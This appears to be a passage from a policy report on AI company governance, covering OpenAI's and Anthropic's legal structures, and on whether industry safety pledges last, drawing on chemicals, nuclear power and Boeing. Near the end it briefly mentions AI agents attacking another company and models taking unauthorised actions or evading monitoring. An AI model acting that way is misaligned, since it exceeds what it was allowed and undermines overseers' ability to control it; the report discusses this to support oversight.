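On 18 May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge adopted its finding. California allows three years to bring a claim that someone has misused a charity's assets. Because the jury decided the case on timing, it never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal, and an antitrust claim was then unresolved (SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI*, 2026).

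The trial made public hundreds of pages of emails, texts and meeting notes, as well as Brockman's diaries. The evidence showed that the founders wanted to overtake Google, which then led the field, and that they considered many ways to raise money, including a cryptocurrency. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had known about plans for a for-profit since 2017 and had registered a company to serve as one. They also said he left after failing to get control of it.

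OpenAI's lawyers chose this evidence to make Musk look like a hypocrite. Still, it suggests that some founders had doubts about the nonprofit within about two years, before OpenAI had any investors. Hart and Zingales's theory can't explain this, because OpenAI had no small shareholders. The founders changed course because they wanted to compete with Google and couldn't afford to. OpenAI has clearly moved away from its founding certificate, but perhaps less far from what its founders privately wanted.

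### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) explains that this form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and trustees now elect their successors.

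The trust holds a single special share, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Their job is to choose directors who will, for example, make sure managers test for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to intervene in ordinary business decisions.

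NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that the trust can appoint four of the seven directors, a majority. But according to Ortutay, the trust elects only three directly. Other shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold most of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. If the trustees and founders disagreed, the trustees could be sure of choosing only three directors.

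It is also unclear who would act if the trustees neglected their duty. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue its trustees, but Anthropic's trust exists to serve a purpose and has no beneficiaries who could sue. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders, who might sue trustees for harming the company, are unlikely to sue them for letting it release a profitable but unsafe model.

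Anthropic originally allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' agreement. An early essay, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Under the rules NPR described after the company's stock market listing, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders' votes. Any one co-founder can therefore stop investors from dissolving the trust, but this means the trust now depends on the goodwill of people it oversees.

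### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion from a private sale to companies including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Anthropic now has the many small shareholders that Hart and Zingales worried about, but they cannot sell the company to a harmful owner. The co-founders control, by majority vote, a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A bidder who bought every other share still could not outvote the founders or replace the trust's directors. Once most of the founders have left, the board will switch to staggered three-year terms, which also defend against takeovers (The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

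Investors can still sell their shares. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, expects the share price to react when Anthropic makes a safety decision that hurts its profits, and investors to press the company as a result. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might delay or give up opportunities for the sake of its mission, so they would have little reason to feel misled. Gadinis thinks being public could also make Anthropic more careful, because it will have to answer more questions.

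On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure and would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, though Anthropic itself will decide how much confidence is enough.

### Staff and suppliers with shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that both companies guarded against the wrong people, since ordinary shareholders could do little to a private AI company. The article calls the more dangerous group "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and whom the company can't do without. OpenAI's board had no legal duty to make money in 2023, but it still gave way to its staff and to Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied the computers OpenAI ran on. The article acknowledges that its account of those events is partly speculation.

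Anthropic's listing greatly raised the financial stakes. Its 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. A safety decision that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the average employee more than $4 million on paper. Tallarita worries that founders and employees could together neutralise the trust if its trustees wanted to hold back a model.

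Wealth could also make employees more independent. Anthropic let them sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, and someone with a few million dollars in the bank can afford to object or resign. Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement. A rich employee would find a similar choice easier, but would also lose more if it lowered the company's value.

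Anthropic's cloud and chip suppliers are in a stronger position than its small investors. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares, and both provide its computing power. Anthropic has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Strategic partners' shares carry no general votes, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, but Anthropic must still pay the partners that supply it.

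Anthropic would still owe these bills during a pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing, so it could pay the first year's share even if it earned nothing. A pause of several years would be far harder to fund. The trustees could appoint directors who wanted one, but the company would still be bound by the contracts.

The Harvard Law Review article considers some remedies. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety targets, but somebody would have to measure safety, and some dangers might appear only long after the shares had paid out. It could also pay staff and suppliers in cash raised through bonds that it needn't repay if it kept to its mission, but it would be hard to find enough lenders who care that much about the mission.

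### Evidence from other companies

Defenders of these structures can point to companies that foundations own or control, which are more common in parts of Europe than in the United States. The research that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews has found that such companies are relatively profitable, and suggests that they resist short-term pressure better. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers and think of themselves as the company's owners. OpenAI lacks this separation because its boards overlap, and Anthropic's trustees may struggle to think of themselves as owners because they serve one-year terms.

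The success of these companies may not carry over to AI. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) point out that the foundations behind Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk want much the same things as other investors, while Bosch and Patagonia have no outside investors. A foundation that wants its company to prosper seldom has to block the company's main product, but the people protecting an AI company's mission may have to stop it from selling its best one.

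Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combined profit-seeking investors with guardians who could override them in favour of a mission that conflicted with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would end sales in Israel by not renewing a licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream there.

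Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board made a similar mistake in 2023. The board apparently acted at least partly out of concern for safety, but most of the directors soon left, and several leading safety researchers later followed. In their view, guardians can harm their mission by using too much power as well as too little. They therefore see the sense in letting Anthropic's investors remove its guardians, though they accept that this weakens the trust.

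Three companies are too few to support a general rule, and Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. Ben & Jerry's arrangement also worked quietly for two decades. Still, the boards of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI both had clear legal authority, and both lost because other people could make it unbearable for them to use that authority.

### Keeping the purpose, losing the promise

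Legal structures have protected control better than they have protected particular promises. OpenAI's nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, although investors pushed for a more conventional corporate structure, and Anthropic's founders can reject any takeover bid. Keeping control matters if the people who hold it want to be careful.

A company's legal structure does less to settle what being careful means. Anthropic's trust already existed when the company dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. The trustees may have thought the change was wise, and the company's legal purpose didn't prevent it, because "responsible" development can include a pause or rule one out.

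Founders who want a specific promise to last could write it into the charter, as Hart and Zingales suggest. For example, Anthropic's charter could require the trustees' consent before the company trained a model that crossed a danger threshold. Rewriting the promise would then take more than a board vote. But if the threshold was badly chosen, as Karnofsky feared any threshold described in advance would be, the company would be stuck with it. Giving trustees a veto over particular models would partly avoid this problem, because they could judge each case separately. OpenAI's safety committee already has something close to that power, and its two formal delays suggest that a company can operate under such a veto.

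## Do safety pledges last without outside enforcement?

Even a good charter or trust leaves insiders, and people they helped to choose, in control of a company's safety promises. AI companies haven't been making such promises long enough to show whether they last under that arrangement. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities and aircraft manufacturers have decades of experience, and the three industries differed considerably in how far outsiders could check and punish companies.

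### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation in the United States, where most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded by adopting Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership.

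Responsible Care's six codes covered matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. They listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes.

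King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, cleaned up faster than other companies. They used the emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They scored each plant by how far its emissions, weighted by toxicity, were above or below the level expected for its size and type. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

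The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. That method uses only data from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. They are therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, but more confident that it didn't help. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could point to real progress even though their competitors were improving at least as fast.

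Companies choose whether to join, which makes such comparisons difficult. A dirty company might join for protection from critics, and a clean one might join because the codes require nothing new of it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if local rules force a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but its plant in Louisiana needn't get any cleaner. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so this increase offset nearly four years of cuts.

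The size of this effect is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by the same economists, found increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis. But neither they nor King and Lenox found any sign that the programme made members cleaner.

### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

The results for accidents were in the opposite direction. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. It estimated that members' plants had 1.3 such accidents per 100 plants each year, 69% fewer than the 4.3 they would have had without the programme.

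This result is weaker than it looks. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12, according to the slides for a talk by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The reduction appears only after correcting for the kind of company that joins, and it is significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was less than a quarter as large. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but it's hard to say how many.

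In the same slides, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest why one programme might have reduced accidents but not pollution. A serious accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Managers can often prevent accidents by being more attentive, and workers help because their own lives are at risk. Cutting emissions usually requires new equipment, and since the law didn't restrict many of the chemicals, a company gained little by releasing less of them. If they are right, members kept the part of the pledge that was in their financial interest, as the incentive view predicts.

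The government published plants' emissions as well, so publicity can't explain the difference. Outsiders could see the pollution, but they had few ways to penalise a company for it.

The trade association later tightened the programme. Its representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, members also needed certification from an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after this change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

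Serious accidents are so rare that a modest improvement would be easy to miss. But the emissions result suggests a gap between means and ends. If auditors certify only that a company has a system for managing waste, the company can pass every audit and still produce as much waste as before.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside stricter government rules. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how utilities that had each behaved like an "island unto itself" came to see the worst-run plants as a threat to them all.

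The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked for models for the oil industry after the 2010 spill, described how INPO worked by then. A team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of them were permanent staff and the rest were on loan from the industry, but never from the utility being inspected. They spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing up and reviewing their findings. INPO paid its own staff about as much as the industry did, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

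INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 utilities' chief executives in a private room and read out every grade. Any chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

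Sites with good grades also paid less for insurance, which came from a mutual company that the utilities owned together. A utility that left INPO would have had to show this insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and none had ever tried.

INPO reported serious problems to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. From late 1984, INPO inspectors repeatedly complained about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The NRC shut the plant in 1987. When the owner submitted a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" because INPO could be polite as long as everyone knew the NRC could step in.

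INPO used norms as well as threats. It spelled out what each job in a plant required, which is close to March and Olsen's logic of appropriateness. Operators who thought of themselves as professionals would have followed some of these rules without any threat, though others might have needed the threat of outside enforcement.

Safety improved a great deal. INPO's president, Jim Ellis, testified in 2010 that the typical reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and that workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six (*World Nuclear News*, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). But he was praising his own organisation, and every utility had joined it, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. Stricter NRC rules after 1979 may also have contributed, as may the profit motive, since reliable plants earn more. In the same testimony,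 Ellis said that reactors had gone from producing 63% of their maximum possible power to 91%.

Critics objected that the industry paid for its own inspections and that the NRC relied on them too much. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the campaign group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The complaint is hard to assess because INPO kept its grades secret from the public. Secrecy probably made plants more candid with inspectors, but it also meant people living near a badly run plant had to trust INPO and the NRC to act.

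### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX

Boeing was long famous for its engineers. A popular explanation for its later troubles is that it lost this identity after merging with McDonnell Douglas, a rival aircraft maker, in 1997. Executives from McDonnell Douglas gained influence and paid more attention to costs and the share price. In 2001 the company moved its headquarters from Seattle, where it designed its airliners, to Chicago. Harry Stonecipher, a former McDonnell Douglas executive who became Boeing's chief executive, said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing ran like a business rather than a great engineering firm.

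Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the causes the committee identified.

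The FAA lets some Boeing employees check designs on its behalf because it can't afford enough experts. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling praised this arrangement as a good example of sharing expertise. House investigators examining the 737 MAX crashes later found that it created conflicts of interest, and that some of these employees hadn't told the FAA about possible safety problems. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

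After the crashes, Boeing set up a board safety committee, a confidential channel for reporting problems and a programme called "Seek, Speak & Listen". Congress ordered an expert review, which appeared in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and drew on seven surveys and over 250 interviews.

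The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing's written procedures matched international standards, but they kept changing, and many employees didn't understand their part in them. The company counted how many people had completed its safety training but didn't measure what they had learned. It encouraged employees to speak but gave little attention to seeking out their views and listening to them. A reorganisation had made it harder for managers to punish the employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf, though managers could still do so through pay and furlough rankings. When asked for evidence that safety came before everything else, Boeing supplied nothing that the panel thought matched the company's description of that commitment.

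A month before the panel reported, the cover over an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's factory hadn't reinstalled four bolts. The FAA limited production of the aircraft to 38 a month. In 2025 American accident investigators blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and oversee its factory workers properly, and criticised the FAA for not dealing with repeated lapses. That autumn the FAA raised the limit to 42 and gave Boeing back some of its power to certify finished aircraft. The production limit gave Boeing a reason to improve its factories that its own safety slogans hadn't.

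### Was the merger to blame?

Some evidence fits the merger story. The FAA panel wrote that Boeing once set the gold standard in human factors, the study of how pilots and machines work together, and that reorganisation, downsizing and the headquarters move had eroded this expertise. Human factors were central to the MAX crashes, because Boeing had misjudged how pilots would react to the software.

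However, the merger took place 14 years before Boeing launched the MAX, and other causes fit the timing better. In 2009, the FAA had expanded Boeing's role in checking its own work. In 2010, Airbus had begun selling a more fuel-efficient rival. Boeing responded by updating an old design instead of creating a new one, and it wanted to finish quickly and spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House committee's full report, covers both the cultural changes after the merger and the competitive pressure.

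The older Boeing was also sometimes slow to admit a fault. Two 737 crashes, in 1991 and 1994, killed 157 people. Boeing spent years disputing that the planes' rudders were responsible before investigators concluded that they probably were.

Competition alone doesn't explain the MAX either. Boeing was also competing with Airbus when it developed the 777, before the merger, and the 777 had no fatal crashes in its first 18 years of service. The 777 was a new design, though, so its engineers had fewer inherited problems to work around. Most likely, competition created the hurry, the FAA's reliance on Boeing removed a check, and the merger left engineers with less power to resist. Researchers could test the merger's role using internal records. If managers overruled engineers about as often on the 777 as on the MAX, Boeing's change of identity would matter much less than people think.

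### What made some pledges last

Drawing on his research on self-regulation, Andrew King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, have someone impartial check compliance, and give members a forum for changing the rules. INPO had all three, while Responsible Care began with only the forum and a fairly distant threat of regulation.

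Inspection and sanctions work much better together. Suppose a precaution costs a company $2 million a year and the penalty for being caught without it is $5 million. If the company has a 30% chance of being caught, skipping the precaution has an expected penalty of only $1.5 million, so the company skips it. If it is certain to be caught, it takes the precaution. But if the penalty is only $1 million, it will skip the precaution even if it is certain to be caught. This may be why outside auditors made so little difference to Responsible Care.

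Offshore oil is a useful comparison because many of the same companies worked under different regulators. From 2004 to 2009, workers in American waters were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked as those in European waters, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. European regulators made companies show that they had a complete system for managing safety, and the American trade association had fought a similar rule for years. Weather, equipment and the mix of contractors also differ between the two regions. Still, a company's identity can't easily explain why it would be more careful in the North Sea than in the Gulf of Mexico.

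The US Navy shows that an organisation can sometimes enforce its own safety rules. Between 1915 and 1963, it lost a submarine outside combat about every three years. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963, killing 129 people, the Navy created the SUBSAFE programme, and by 2011 it had not lost a submarine that the programme had certified. Managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third group checks compliance. However, the Navy has no customers who might leave if safety checks slow it down.

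### Whether AI companies meet the conditions

| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Boeing | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong | Weak, since Airbus can gain from Boeing's failures | Mixed |
| Inspection | Self-assessment until 2005 | Peers, every two years | Partly by Boeing's own staff | Voluntary and uneven |
| Sanctions | Almost none from the association | Higher premiums, lost jobs, closure | Weak before the crashes, stronger since | Weak in the US, stronger in the EU |
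| Visible failures | Accidents and reported emissions | Accidents and shutdowns | Crashes | Some |
| Did the pledge last? | Perhaps on accidents, not on pollution | Largely | No | Too early to say |

One AI company's problems affect the others to some extent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down. But a company can also gain from a rival's problems, as OpenAI did when it announced a Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic's talks failed. American nuclear utilities, by contrast, mostly served their own regions, so they had little reason to welcome each other's problems.

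A joint safety programme can also weaken the reason companies created it, which is that one company's accident hurts the others. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that a chemical company's accident harmed other companies more after Bhopal, and less after the industry had set up its programme. This helped careful companies when others had accidents. But if the public stops blaming every company for one company's accident, the others have less reason to make that company improve.

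Inspection has improved since METR's staff got desks at Anthropic, but each AI company still chooses its own evaluators and negotiates what they may see. INPO inspected every nuclear utility and compared them on one scale. An AI equivalent would need inspectors who understand the most advanced models, and the obvious candidates work for competitors. Nuclear plants used a few well-known designs, so a visiting engineer could learn few trade secrets. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn secrets worth billions of dollars. Former employees, or evaluators with no stake in any AI company, would be safer choices, though someone would have to pay them industry salaries.

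INPO's link to insurance would also be hard to copy. The nuclear mutual insured the utilities' own plants, so the utilities that owned it had a direct interest in preventing damage, whereas the worst AI accidents would mostly hurt people outside the companies that caused them.

Binding rules now provide some sanctions. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate, so the embarrassment of a public finding would probably matter more than the fine. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at the same rate, and the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. No American agency has a power over AI models comparable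 to the NRC's power to close a reactor. Companies can also still rewrite the frameworks that SB 53 makes them follow.

Many AI failures happen inside the company that built the model, which makes them easier to hide than plane crashes or chemical explosions. Outsiders may learn of them only if the company discloses them, and it may disclose fewer if it expects to be punished for doing so. INPO partly solved this problem by counting minor failures, such as automatic shutdowns, so that it could identify badly run plants before a meltdown. AI companies could similarly report how often their models take unauthorised actions or evade monitoring, using definitions that they can't change on their own.

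Even visible accidents lose their influence with time. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, oil companies promised large sums for research on cleaning up spills. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that they soon forgot these promises, and neither they nor the government was ready for the next great spill, 21 years later. By contrast, INPO inspected nuclear plants every two years, so its oversight did not depend on people remembering Three Mile Island.
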